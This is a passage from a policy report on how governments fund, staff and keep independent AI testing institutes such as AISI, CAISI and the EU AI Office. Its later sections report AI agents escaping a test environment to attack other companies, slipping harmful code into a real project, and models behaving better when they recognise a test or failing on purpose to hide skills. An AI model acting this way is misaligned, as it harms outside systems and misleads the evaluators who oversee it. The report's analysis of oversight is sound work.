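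IFP budgets computing at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, or about $5.7 million of its $84 million. The Federation of American Scientists expects much higher spending on facilities for the larger centre it proposes. Its *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates $155 million to $275 million to set the centre up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run it. The same proposal, also published by the think tank IAPS, recommends a modest computing cluster secure enough to hold companies' models, and access to other departments' classified computers for the most secret work.

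The two budgets differ partly because they assume different kinds of access to models. An institute that sends questions to a model on the developer's servers needs little hardware of its own. One that wants to run the model itself, or use secret questions that must never reach a company's servers, needs a facility secure against foreign intelligence services. A government could start with the first kind of access and rent time on its existing classified systems when it needs the second.

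### Longer tasks cost more

Many evaluations used to be short questions that cost little to ask thousands of times. Agents now work for hours, and evaluators have to pay for every step. If IFP's $5.7 million had to cover ten tests on each of 20 models a year, each test would get $28,500, enough for about 170 runs at $168 each. AISI's February 2026 estimate implied that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was growing 5.9-fold a year. If the cost of a run grew in proportion, after a year the same money would buy only 29 runs, too few to measure a rare failure.

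The median cost of solving Zero Energy, however, fell by 61% in the two months between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Overall computing costs could rise or fall, because each new model does old tasks more cheaply but also makes longer tasks worth testing.

Nothing similar lowers the cost of comparing models with human experts. A task 5.9 times as long as The Last Ones, AISI's 20-hour cyber range, would take an expert about 118 hours, or three working weeks, and hiring five experts would cost about $99,000. Few good security specialists can spare three weeks, whatever the pay. Evaluators will probably have to rely more on experts' estimates of how long a task would take, which are cheaper but less reliable.

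Calendar time may become the tightest limit. Evaluators can run a hundred copies of an agent at once, but they cannot finish a five-day task in two days. If they have only a week before a release, a fault on the fourth day would leave too little time to rerun the test. Agents that work longer also need closer watching, such as the live monitoring that AISI added after its incident in the summer of 2026.

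### Can AI do the testing?

AI already does some of the evaluation work. AISI's red team builds tools that use language models to attack other models' safeguards, and AISI has used an AI grader to score laboratory protocols. In June 2026 AISI released parts of its evaluation software, and other institutes can reuse that code instead of writing their own.

Reading records of what AI agents did is an obvious job to automate. Suppose an institute has 1,000 records, and each takes a person an hour to read. One person would need about half a year to read them all, at a cost of $168,000. If an AI model reads them all and staff check a random fifth, as the engineers did with the Gujarat pollution readings, the staff cost falls to $34,000. The check also shows how often the AI model is wrong.

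Automation reduces the need for staff who write code and read records much more than the need for people who can decide which dangers matter. Someone still has to notice when a test no longer resembles a real attack. A few engineers with good tools may therefore be enough to run the tests, but the institute still needs senior people, who are the hardest to hire.

The best models for this work also belong to the companies under test. A developer's normal model may refuse to write an attack, so evaluators need a version with fewer safeguards, which the company can withdraw. A grader from the same company as the tested model may have been trained on similar data and miss the same mistakes. An institute can reduce this dependence by using one company's model to check another's, but Washington could still cut off access to both. The institute can avoid that problem by running open-weight models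 on its own classified computers. These models lag the best closed models by some months, so they tend to miss what only the newest models can do.

### Is it enough to check the companies' work?

Supporters of public institutes often argue that a government only needs staff good enough to check what AI companies report, not staff as good as the companies' own. The UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) was never meant to build frontier models. Its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, emphasises tests that only governments can run because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. Weapons scientists in public laboratories already have that knowledge, and AI companies compete much less for them than for AI researchers.

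The argument works well for some claims. If a developer reports that its model solved 40 of 100 tasks, a competent team can rerun the tasks to check. At IFP's own rates, its smaller budget of $26 million would pay for about 57 staff, enough for basic tests of the main risks. Small teams have sometimes done more than basic tests. CAISI, a fraction of OpenAI's size, showed that attackers could exploit flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI's engineers had judged harmless.

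A developer's most important claim is usually that its model cannot do something dangerous, or that nobody can get past its safeguards. Rerunning the company's tests cannot settle whether this is true. To challenge the claim, an evaluator has to find a method the company missed, so its best people need to be about as good as the company's best at drawing out a model's abilities.

Evaluating a model still requires far fewer people than building one. A dozen or so excellent specialists in each important area might be enough, with less specialised staff to run the tests. Comparing AISI with CAISI suggests that a handful is too few, however good they are. Transformer notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI's political troubles and the ban on publishing could explain part of that gap, so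 it is weak evidence about the effect of staff numbers.

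## Can a public evaluator be independent of both companies and ministers?

A public institute has no model to sell, but it still depends on companies and ministers who might want a particular result. Companies supply the models it tests and employ many of the specialists it would like to hire. Ministers set its budget and remit, and usually have the final say over what it publishes. The institute can therefore drift towards the interests of the companies it oversees, which is known as capture, or come under political control. Political control did more damage than capture in the United States in 2026, when the White House took over much of the direction of federal AI testing without any change in the law.

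### What companies can give or withhold

An institute that relies on companies' goodwill for access to new models has a reason to soften its findings. AISI has not obviously done so. It has reported unauthorised actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and simulated supply-chain attacks by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But it did not name the companies behind particular weaknesses in monitoring, and outsiders cannot tell whether it withheld the names as good security practice or for fear of losing access.

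Gifts from companies are a newer form of dependence. In October 2026 the British government announced a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, with £100 million of public money for a new laboratory. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026), citing the Cabinet Office, reported that OpenAI would add £100 million in computing and model credits and that Anthropic would add up to £100 million in credits and technical support. Both would also give the laboratory access to relevant models. None of this is cash, and serving a model probably costs a company less than its list price, so the gifts probably cost the donors less than their stated value. Even so, companies could supply two-thirds of the laboratory's resources.

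How much this matters depends on what the laboratory does. If it uses the models to develop medical countermeasures, it is like a customer with a large discount. If it also judges whether those models help people make pathogens, it will be assessing its biggest donors. Leaving AISI to judge biological risk would avoid most of the conflict, because its £120 million from the same announcement is public money.

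The American centre has a research agreement with Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing services to AI developers. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the agreement's first product, a set of 600 chemistry questions that could serve good or bad purposes. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which got about half the answers right, and the best got about 67%. The models also usually answered questions that they had flagged as potentially dangerous.

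The arrangement is still awkward because Meta, which builds frontier models, bought a 49% stake in Scale in 2025. Supplying training data is also a large part of Scale's business, and the test is useful only if the questions stay out of training data. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that officials must interpret the results themselves. This division of labour is sensible, provided the centre has enough staff to notice a badly designed question.

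### Staff who come from the companies and go back

Many of the best evaluators have worked for AI companies, and many will do so again. They could go easy on a future employer. Research on other agencies supports this concern in some cases and contradicts it in others.

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also lenient towards other firms that might have hired them. The resulting patents were of lower quality, judging by how often later patents cited them.

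DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, found nearly the opposite among lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator. They studied 336 lawyers across 284 accounting cases. Those who later joined private law firms had, on average, pursued their cases more aggressively, though some groups showed signs of leniency.

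One plausible reason for the difference is that lawyers build a reputation with future employers by winning hard cases, whereas few people notice when a patent examiner rightly refuses an application. Evaluators who break a model's safeguards can build a reputation in the same way, but only if they can publish the work. A ban on publishing would remove one of their best reasons to be tough.

Rules can reduce the remaining risk. An institute can keep recent employees of a company away from decisions about its models, make staff sell their shares, and require them to declare any talks about future jobs. A long ban on returning to industry would be stricter but would put off the recruits that AISI's two-year appointments are meant to attract.

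### New names and new remits in 2025

The UK government changed its institute's name and remit in February 2025. It announced that the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons and cyberattacks. The same press release announced a partnership with Anthropic to bring AI into public services, so the department in charge of testing Anthropic's models was also pursuing a partnership with the company.

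When Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute four months later, he said "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and told the centre to guard against burdensome regulation abroad. Its third name came from the president's campaign to promote the term "super intelligence". *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the homeland security secretary correcting a reporter who said "AI" at a briefing about a nationwide halt to flights.

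Changes like these are not necessarily improper. Elected ministers are entitled to decide which risks a public body studies, and AISI's work on hacking and biology grew after its name changed. But when ministers drop a topic, the government has only the companies' word on it. Interference is more serious when officials suppress or soften the institute's findings.

### How American testing moved to the White House

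According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), President Trump rejected a stronger draft order on AI testing hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May 2026, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The Portland Medium reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing the order with the White House, and that some companies wanted a shorter review of perhaps 14 days.

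The version he signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, allows up to 30 days, so the companies did not get everything they wanted. According to the Federal Register text, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the agency that defends civilian networks, had 60 days to build a classified test of models' hacking skills and set a threshold. The NSA's director decides which models cross it and must first consult several officials, but the order names nobody from the Commerce Department among them. NIST, a Commerce agency, is only consulted on building the test, and the order does not mention CAISI.

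The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, so no outsider with technical expertise can catch a mistake. It wants NIST to publish criteria for "trusted partners", the organisations that get early access to the most capable models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order provided no new funding and left it unclear who would have the resources to build the tests.

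A week after the order, news reports said that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of leading models. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) attributes this to several people familiar with the matter. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House on 26 June asking it to let the centre keep publishing where possible. His main argument was about competition with China. He wrote that CAISI's public reports on flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid them, and that open findings help researchers outside government.

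The halt was not complete. In late July, six weeks after those news reports, CAISI and AISI published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. NIST is still consulting the public on draft guidance, and Scale could publish its chemistry test. But the centre has stopped reporting publicly on American models. One published assessment is thin evidence of a policy. Still, if officials publish bad news about Chinese models and withhold it about American ones, readers will discount their findings on both.

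The centre's lines of authority also changed. Around April, Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to help manage CAISI, according to Reuters, citing The Information. The three senior CAISI officials due to move to the White House will report to them. In November, ABC News reported that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials. Critics feared that the White House would alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money.

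Both views could be right. A centre with $10 million a year and no permanent head has little influence to lose. But outsiders will not be able to tell whether the White House has changed a finding, because the centre no longer publishes findings to compare with its later decisions.

### The unpublished framework

The order also called for a voluntary framework for how developers would hand over their models. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. On 4 August the administration reviewed the framework with leading companies at the White House. Forlini (2026) wrote in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework it reviewed today* that only selected companies would know the details.

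Even the companies do not have a copy of the final text. Axios later reported that they had sent back edits to the draft, but the White House let nobody scan or photograph the final version, so they were working largely from memory. Sources said the text had no process for reporting incidents publicly and left open who would examine the models. One source said the definition of a covered model amounted to telling companies that they would know one when they built it.

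Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports further details from people familiar with the process. The framework appears to cover closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, without clearly defining either condition. Open-weight models seem to be excluded. Companies submit a model shortly before launch, and it then stays in a secure environment where even their own staff may have limited access. Some smaller developers fear that customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models, while others expect to benefit from fewer hurdles.

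The arrangement combines both threats to independence. A few large companies helped to write rules that their smaller rivals have not seen, which is how capture often begins. The government also gains influence over the large companies, because it can favour or punish them under rules that nobody outside can check. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the law firm Skadden's advice to clients, warns that companies that decline to take part may be at a disadvantage in winning federal contracts or early access to other companies' models.

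In September, more than two dozen organisations of the left and right asked for the White House AI framework to be published, according to Gold (2026), *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for its release under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September. The group argues in Allen (2026), *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, that an administration with a record of retaliating against AI companies should not choose in secret which ones may release products. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, is co-sponsoring the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would give oversight to a civilian agency.

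The government replied on 30 October by withholding everything. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the official letter and index. They cover 30 records totalling 60 pages:

- the framework itself, seven pages long and dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of an executive order from May, which the government gave as its record of the legal authority for the framework
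- 28 emails and letters, 46 pages in all, telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model.

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration refused despite an agreement the two sides reached in September. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons by 6 November, and there is no sign that the text has been published since.

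### Reasons for secrecy

Some of what an evaluator knows would be dangerous to publish, such as a test question about making a nerve agent and its marking scheme, which together form a partial recipe. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, opposes the order's secrecy but accepts that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Secrecy also keeps test questions out of training data.

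Companies also have legitimate secrets. The government withheld the partner emails partly because the names came from companies' confidential customer lists. A developer that expects an institute to publish everything will share less with it, and would probably start by withholding training details and internal incident reports, which are hardest for outsiders to get elsewhere.

The government also invoked its right to withhold internal advice, on the ground that officials speak more frankly in private. Some evidence on this comes from the Federal Reserve, where members of the interest-rate committee learned in 1993 that the public would eventually be able to read transcripts of their meetings. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) compares what members said before and after. Less experienced members came better prepared and used more figures, but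 they also engaged less with their colleagues and followed scripts more. The paper concludes that the gain in preparation probably outweighed the loss in discussion.

### Reasons to publish

Errors in secret tests can last for years. AISI disclosed that a mistake in its Zero Energy range had given the models too much access, so readers could discount the result. If the NSA's benchmark has a similar fault, only people with security clearances can find it, including some who built the benchmark. Hickok points out that the order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress or give Congress's auditors a role.

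Publication also protects an institute from ministers, because it is harder to soften a finding that is already public. A government that wants others to rely on its tests has to disclose something about them. Hickok doubts that foreign governments will accept the NSA's word that a model is safe to use. She contrasts the order with drug approval and vehicle safety, where agencies publish their criteria and outsiders can eventually examine the records.

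There are strong reasons to keep particular questions, flaws and recipes secret, but much weaker ones to withhold the definition of a covered model or the criteria officials use to choose partners. The government told Protect Democracy that it could not separate out a single releasable passage from 60 pages. That may be true of the emails, but it is hard to believe of the whole framework, especially since officials read its text aloud to competing companies.

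### Publishing after a delay

The Fed waits five years before releasing the Greenbook, which lets staff write frankly and keeps markets from reacting to every draft. Outsiders can still check the forecasts once they are released, but they could not check the work of an institute that never published.

Five years is too long to withhold findings about AI models. A leading model is obsolete within a year, and open-weight models tend to match its hacking skills within months. Once anyone can download a model with a given skill, there is little point in hiding that a closed model had it first. The delay could therefore vary by finding.

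| Finding | Main reason to wait | When the reason mostly lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Which models the institute tested, for how long and with what access | Hardly any | At the model's release |
| Scores and overall judgement of risk | Attackers learn which model to use | At release, or once defenders have had some warning |
| A way past a model's safeguards | Attackers could copy it | When the developer has fixed it |
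| Test questions and software | Developers could train on them | When the institute retires the test |
| Details of a company's training methods | Rivals could copy them | After a few model generations |
| Weapons recipes | Dangerous in themselves | Possibly never |

A delay before publication gives ministers time to have a report rewritten. To make changes detectable, the institute can publish a cryptographic fingerprint, a short string of characters computed from the text, on the day it finishes the report. Nobody can work out the report from the fingerprint, but changing a single word would produce a different one. When the report comes out a year later, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and check whether the text is the original. The fingerprint would also show that a report exists, though it would not force the government to release it.

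### What happens to official budget forecasts

Governments have faced pressure to produce convenient numbers for much longer in public finance. Finance ministries forecast economic growth and the budget balance, and an optimistic forecast lets a government promise tax cuts or spending without admitting that it will have to borrow. Statisticians later publish the actual figures, so economists can measure the bias in the forecasts.

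Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, did this for 33 countries. The average errors were all in the same direction:

| Years ahead | Growth forecast too high by (percentage points) | Budget balance forecast too high by (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The bias was larger during booms and in euro countries, which had agreed to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP. The rule gave governments a reason to forecast that they would meet it, which was easier than cutting spending to do so. An AI threshold could have the same effect, because officials will want a low score if a high one means delaying a popular product from a national champion.

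Chile did better. From 2000 its governments set the budget using estimates of trend growth and the long-run price of copper, the country's main export, and asked panels of outside experts for both figures. Frankel found no over-optimism in Chile's official forecasts, even in the 2002 to 2007 boom. This may be partly luck, since copper prices rose faster than almost anyone expected and made every forecast look cautious.

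Later studies compare countries with and without independent fiscal bodies. *Over-optimistic Official Forecasts and Fiscal Rules in the Eurozone* (Frankel and Schreger, 2013) found that governments whose deficits were already above 3% were especially prone to predicting a rapid recovery, and that this bias was smaller in countries with an independent fiscal institution. *Independent Fiscal Councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, 2019) also linked such bodies to more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts. A government that creates a watchdog may already be more careful than one that doesn't, so the true effect is probably smaller than these comparisons suggest.

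Formal independence is also not enough if a body relies on the government for its facts. Merola and Pérez (2013), in *Fiscal Forecast Errors*, compared governments' forecasts with those of the European Commission and the OECD. The Commission's and the OECD's forecasts had political biases similar to the governments', apparently because their staff relied on information from the governments. An AI institute that relies on a developer's unverified account of its training or internal tests could inherit the developer's optimism in the same way.

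### Which protections worked

Debrun and Kinda (2014), in *Strengthening Post-Crisis Fiscal Credibility*, looked at which features of fiscal councils go with better results. The kind of council mattered more than simply having one. The effective councils were operationally independent of politicians, produced or publicly assessed budget forecasts, were prominent in public debate, and had an explicit mandate to monitor the government's fiscal rules.

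Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has most of these features. The Chancellor, George Osborne, set it up in 2010. He said the Treasury's three-year-ahead deficit forecasts had been off by an average of £40 billion over the previous decade, almost always on the optimistic side. By law the OBR must publish at least two forecasts a year and can demand the government information it needs. A committee of MPs can veto the appointment or dismissal of its chair. Independence removes the political reason for optimism, but forecasters can be too optimistic for other reasons, and for years the OBR expected productivity to recover faster than it did.

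In September 2022 the government announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without asking the OBR for a forecast. Investors sold government bonds, and the government reversed most of the cuts within weeks. The missing forecast was not the only reason for the sell-off, but its absence was conspicuous because people expected one. Parliament has since allowed the OBR to publish its own assessment if a government again announces a large enough package without requesting a forecast.

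Fixed terms have protected officials less well. Hungary's Fiscal Council, whose members had long fixed terms, criticised the government's budget in 2010, and the government responded by abolishing the council's staff. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after a weak jobs report, with more than two years left in her four-year term. A fixed term makes it politically harder to dismiss someone, but a determined government may still do it.

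Neither AI institute has much protection of this kind.

| Protection | Federal Reserve | OBR | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Its own earnings | Several years, from the Treasury | Several years, from its department | Set annually by Congress |
| Fixed term for leaders | 14 years for governors | 5 years, with MPs' veto on dismissal | None in law | None |
| Legal right to information | Yes, from banks | Yes, from government | No | No |
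| Regular publication | Staff forecasts after about 5 years | At least two forecasts a year, by law | At its own and ministers' discretion | Reports on US models apparently stopped |

AISI's position is better than CAISI's mainly because British ministers have so far wanted it to speak publicly. Its directors published their November 2026 warning because the Prime Minister asked them to, and a different prime minister could have kept it private. A legal duty to publish a list of the models tested, and a judgement on each by a fixed date, would cost almost nothing and would make a missing report as noticeable as the missing OBR forecast was. A similar duty in the United States would not have stopped the White House from moving staff or choosing a new director, but the administration would have had to ask Congress before ending the reports.

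More distance from ministers has a drawback when an evaluator faces pressure from elsewhere. AISI regained early access to American models in October because a British minister lobbied for it, and a body as detached as the OBR might have had nobody to lobby on its behalf. Ministers can help an institute get models without having any say over its findings, but its founding rules have to set out that division before the first serious disagreement.

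## What speaks against an in-house body, and would another arrangement do better?

An institute with good staff, early access and legal protection from ministers could still be a mistake if its tests are too poor to act on, or if someone else could do the job as well for less. Some critics also think official testing itself does harm.

### Are the tests good enough to act on?

In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (2026), Wallsten, who heads the Technology Policy Institute in Washington, doubts that anyone can test a frontier model exhaustively. The same model can help with medical research or weapons design depending on the prompt, so no fixed set of questions covers what it might do. He would rather spend about $12 million a year on some fourteen scholars who study how companies and governments behave and would need no access to the models.

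The methods are also young. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) found no standards for the quality of such evaluations. They wanted tests that measure what they claim to measure, give results that hold outside the test, and are easy for others to reproduce and reuse. AISI has since closed some of that gap by publishing guidance, agreed with other institutes, on choosing benchmarks, keeping settings and scoring comparable, and drawing out a model's abilities. But guidance on method still leaves a lot to the tester. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that developers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and do not have to disclose these as decisions.

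A harder problem is that models can often distinguish tests from real use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models a mix of records from tests and from real use. Given one record of each kind, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models are probably better at this.

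Suppose a model breaks a rule 5% of the time when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested and 0.5% of the time when it does, and that it recognises 80% of tests. The evaluator will measure a rate of 1.4% (0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 0.5%), less than a third of the real one. Running the test more often won't help, because the extra runs have the same bias. Replaying real conversations, as OpenAI's researchers did, makes a test harder to recognise. Evaluators with access to a model's internals can also suppress the signals associated with recognising a test. Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and the model then misbehaved more in some tests.

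The objection that a model may act differently when it knows it is being tested is strong for tests of behaviour, including developers' own. It is much weaker for tests of skill. A model could hide a skill by failing on purpose, but one that takes over a simulated network in every run has the skill, whether or not it knew the network was simulated.

Governments also make decisions about particular models regardless of the state of the science. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. Wallsten's scholars could have analyzed the incentives on each side, but they could not have determined whether the models were dangerous enough to justify the ban.

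### Could an official pass make things worse?

SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* quotes Diana Kelley of Noma Security, which sells security products for AI. She warned that a voluntary process without independent testing, clear thresholds and consequences for failure "could look reassuring without materially reducing risk."

Suppose that ten of 100 new models have a dangerous ability, and that the institute's tests detect it 60% of the time and never raise a false alarm. The tests catch six of the ten. The other four pass along with the 90 harmless models, so about 4% of the models that pass are dangerous, down from 10% before testing. The tests have helped if everyone stays careful. But suppose developers treat a pass as proof of safety and drop their safeguards, so that each dangerous model that passes does three times as much damage.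 Those four models then do as much damage as twelve would have done with safeguards, which is worse than the ten the world would have faced without tests.

How much people relax depends partly on what the institute claims. According to AISI's founding document, the institute does not aim to designate any system as "safe". The Federation of American Scientists proposal discussed below would have testers choose among "exceeds threshold", "does not exceed threshold" and "undetermined", so they could honestly report that they ran out of time. An institute can also state how long it tested a model and with what access.

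A clean report from the developer can also give false assurance, and outsiders know even less about how hard the company looked for problems. Kelley's warning applies most to the unpublished American framework, where customers may treat participation as government approval but cannot find out what the government checked.

### Do public testers crowd out private ones?

A public institute could leave less work for private and non-profit evaluators. Few people make this argument outright, but it follows from the case for a private market in evaluation. A developer may have only a week for outside testers before a launch. If it gives that week to a public institute, which charges nothing, it has less reason to pay a private firm or let in a non-profit. The institute also hires from the same small pool of people. The European think tank interface wants outside assessments to be the default under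 the EU's Code of Practice, with an exemption only for a company that cannot find a qualified assessor in a four-week search. One of its reasons is that new evaluators need to know they will have customers.

Losing private testers would matter because they may look in different places. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) lists diversity of methods among the main benefits of outside assessment. If two testers work independently and each has an even chance of finding a weakness, at least one will find it 75% of the time, but the second adds almost nothing if they share methods and blind spots.

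So far, public money seems to have created more private work than it has displaced. AISI has bought cyber ranges from SpecterOps and gives away software that METR and Epoch AI use, and donors committed about $71 million to METR while AISI was growing. This evidence is weak because it can't account for firms that never started. A government can reduce the risk of displacing private evaluators by asking developers to give its institute time in addition to what they give other evaluators.

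### Does testing give the state too much power?

Hickok asks who may test the leading American models, under what conditions, and who learns the results. These questions are most pressing when the tester is an intelligence agency. The NSA breaks into foreign computers and protects American ones, and the June order allows the government up to 30 days with a model that has advanced hacking abilities before trusted partners receive it. If the model finds unknown flaws in widely used software, the agency might prefer to keep them secret. American agencies already have a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to report a flaw to the software's maker or keep it for their own use.

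According to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), five Democratic senators asked the administration in August how it would classify models as security risks, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal. They argued that unpredictable restrictions could push businesses and governments towards Chinese models.

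These are good reasons to limit what the state may do with a model, but weaker reasons not to employ testers. The US government restricted Anthropic's models while its own civilian testing centre had $10 million a year. Cutting that centre further would have left officials with the same power and less information. Leaving testing to companies also concentrates power. When Anthropic and OpenAI limited access to their best hacking models in spring 2026, the companies alone chose who would have time to prepare.

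Governments can have a civilian institute test models, let a separate body decide on release, and give intelligence agencies access no earlier than other defenders get it. They can also keep the test questions secret while publishing the rule that determines which models they review, a compromise that Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* recommends.

### Can testing itself cause harm?

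Getting a model to show its full abilities usually means turning off its safeguards, which makes an accident more likely. Anthropic acted on this worry in the summer of 2026, when it paused some outside hacking tests after AISI's agents tried to slip harmful code into a real project.

Developers had worse accidents than AISI did. An OpenAI agent reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in other companies' software and attacked Hugging Face. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the first documented case of an AI agent escaping its test environment and attacking another company's systems. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked into three other organisations during testing (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*).

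AISI found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. At that rate, they would occur in about eight of every hundred extra runs. If a dozen governments each built an institute and repeated the same dangerous test, they would multiply the risk and learn little. But AISI had deliberately connected those agents to the internet, which most hacking tests don't require. Testing offline is less realistic but prevents most harm to outsiders. It doesn't prevent all of it, since OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment that was supposed to be secure.

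Closing the public institutes would not stop the developers' tests, which caused most of the damage. The objection does give institutes a reason to be selective about the dangerous tests they run. They can check a company's riskiest results by reading its complete logs, and run dangerous tests themselves only for questions the company did not investigate.

### Five arrangements compared

None of these objections rules out public testing, but another arrangement might bring the same benefits with less risk or expense. The table compares five arrangements. The costs come from proposals that differ in scope, so they are only a rough guide.

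| Arrangement | Public cost per year | Speed | Access | Independence | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full in-house institute | About $84m, by IFP's estimate for the US | Years to build, then days per model | By agreement in the UK and US, by law in the EU | No income from developers, but open to political pressure | Through a minister to parliament |
| Small expert team that commissions and checks work | About €9m, estimated from the EU's contracts | At least six months to sign contracts, then on call | Whatever the government can pass on to contractors | Depends on who else pays the contractors | Officials answer for tests they did not run |
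| Federally funded research centres | $20m to $50m for hacking tests, and more in the first year | Faster with an existing centre, 12 to 18 months for a new one | By agreement with developers | No income from developers, nearly all of it from government | Classified report to the sponsoring agency |
| Licensed private auditors | Low, because developers pay | Needs a new law first, then quick | Could be the deepest, including company records | Weak if developers choose and pay the auditor | The government can withdraw a licence |
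| Pooled international testing | About $2.6m per country if ten share a basic centre | Slow, because members must agree | Depends on the home governments of the developers | Hard for any one government to control | Spread thinly over several governments |

### What the EU's contracts show about commissioning

The EU AI Office is the best test of the small expert team because it has the strongest legal powers of any body in this field, a modest staff, and contracts with outside evaluators. Stan put its model evaluation unit at 36 people in July 2026. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a slightly higher figure for staff working on AI safety, and McNeil reported that the Commission was adding 38 people to monitor companies. Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation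 of at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, divides the contracts into six lots, worth €9,080,000 in total according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five lots cover weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control, harmful manipulation and "sociotechnical" risks, and the sixth pays for software and methods for testing agents. Contractors on the five risk lots work out with the AI Office how a model might cause harm and what the thresholds should be, build tests that only the Commission can use, and carry out complex evaluations on request.

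If all the contracts last three years, as the one on weapons does, they cost about €3 million a year. Forty staff at an assumed €150,000 each would add €6 million. IFP's American centre would cost roughly eight times as much. But the average lot is worth about €1.5 million, enough for two or three tests as demanding as AISI's Zero Energy over the three years. The Commission can therefore cover every major risk, but not in much depth.

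Commissioning has also been slow to start. The Commission wrote the notice before August 2025, and the winners announced their contracts at least six months later, in February 2026. If the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated, it grows about 2.4-fold in six months. The on-call arrangement should make later tests much quicker.

Contractors may not give a government a second opinion, because few organisations can do the work. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI, 2026) lists SecureBio and SaferAI as partners on the weapons contract, and FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on manipulation. SecureBio (2026) had already won a contract from CAISI to develop biological tests, so a weakness in its methods could affect both governments' results. According to Find a Tender, the British government's procurement site,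 a UK department awarded SaferAI a contract of about £63,500 without a competition, "for technical reasons". Technopolis Group, the consultancy that won the sociotechnical work, had earlier helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice that developers now follow.

The European Commission seems aware of the problem. Its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, describes a plan to score outside evaluators on their expertise and on their freedom from a developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The plan mainly concerns the evaluators that companies use to meet their obligations. If the AI Office applied the same standard strictly to its own contractors, it would have even fewer to choose from.

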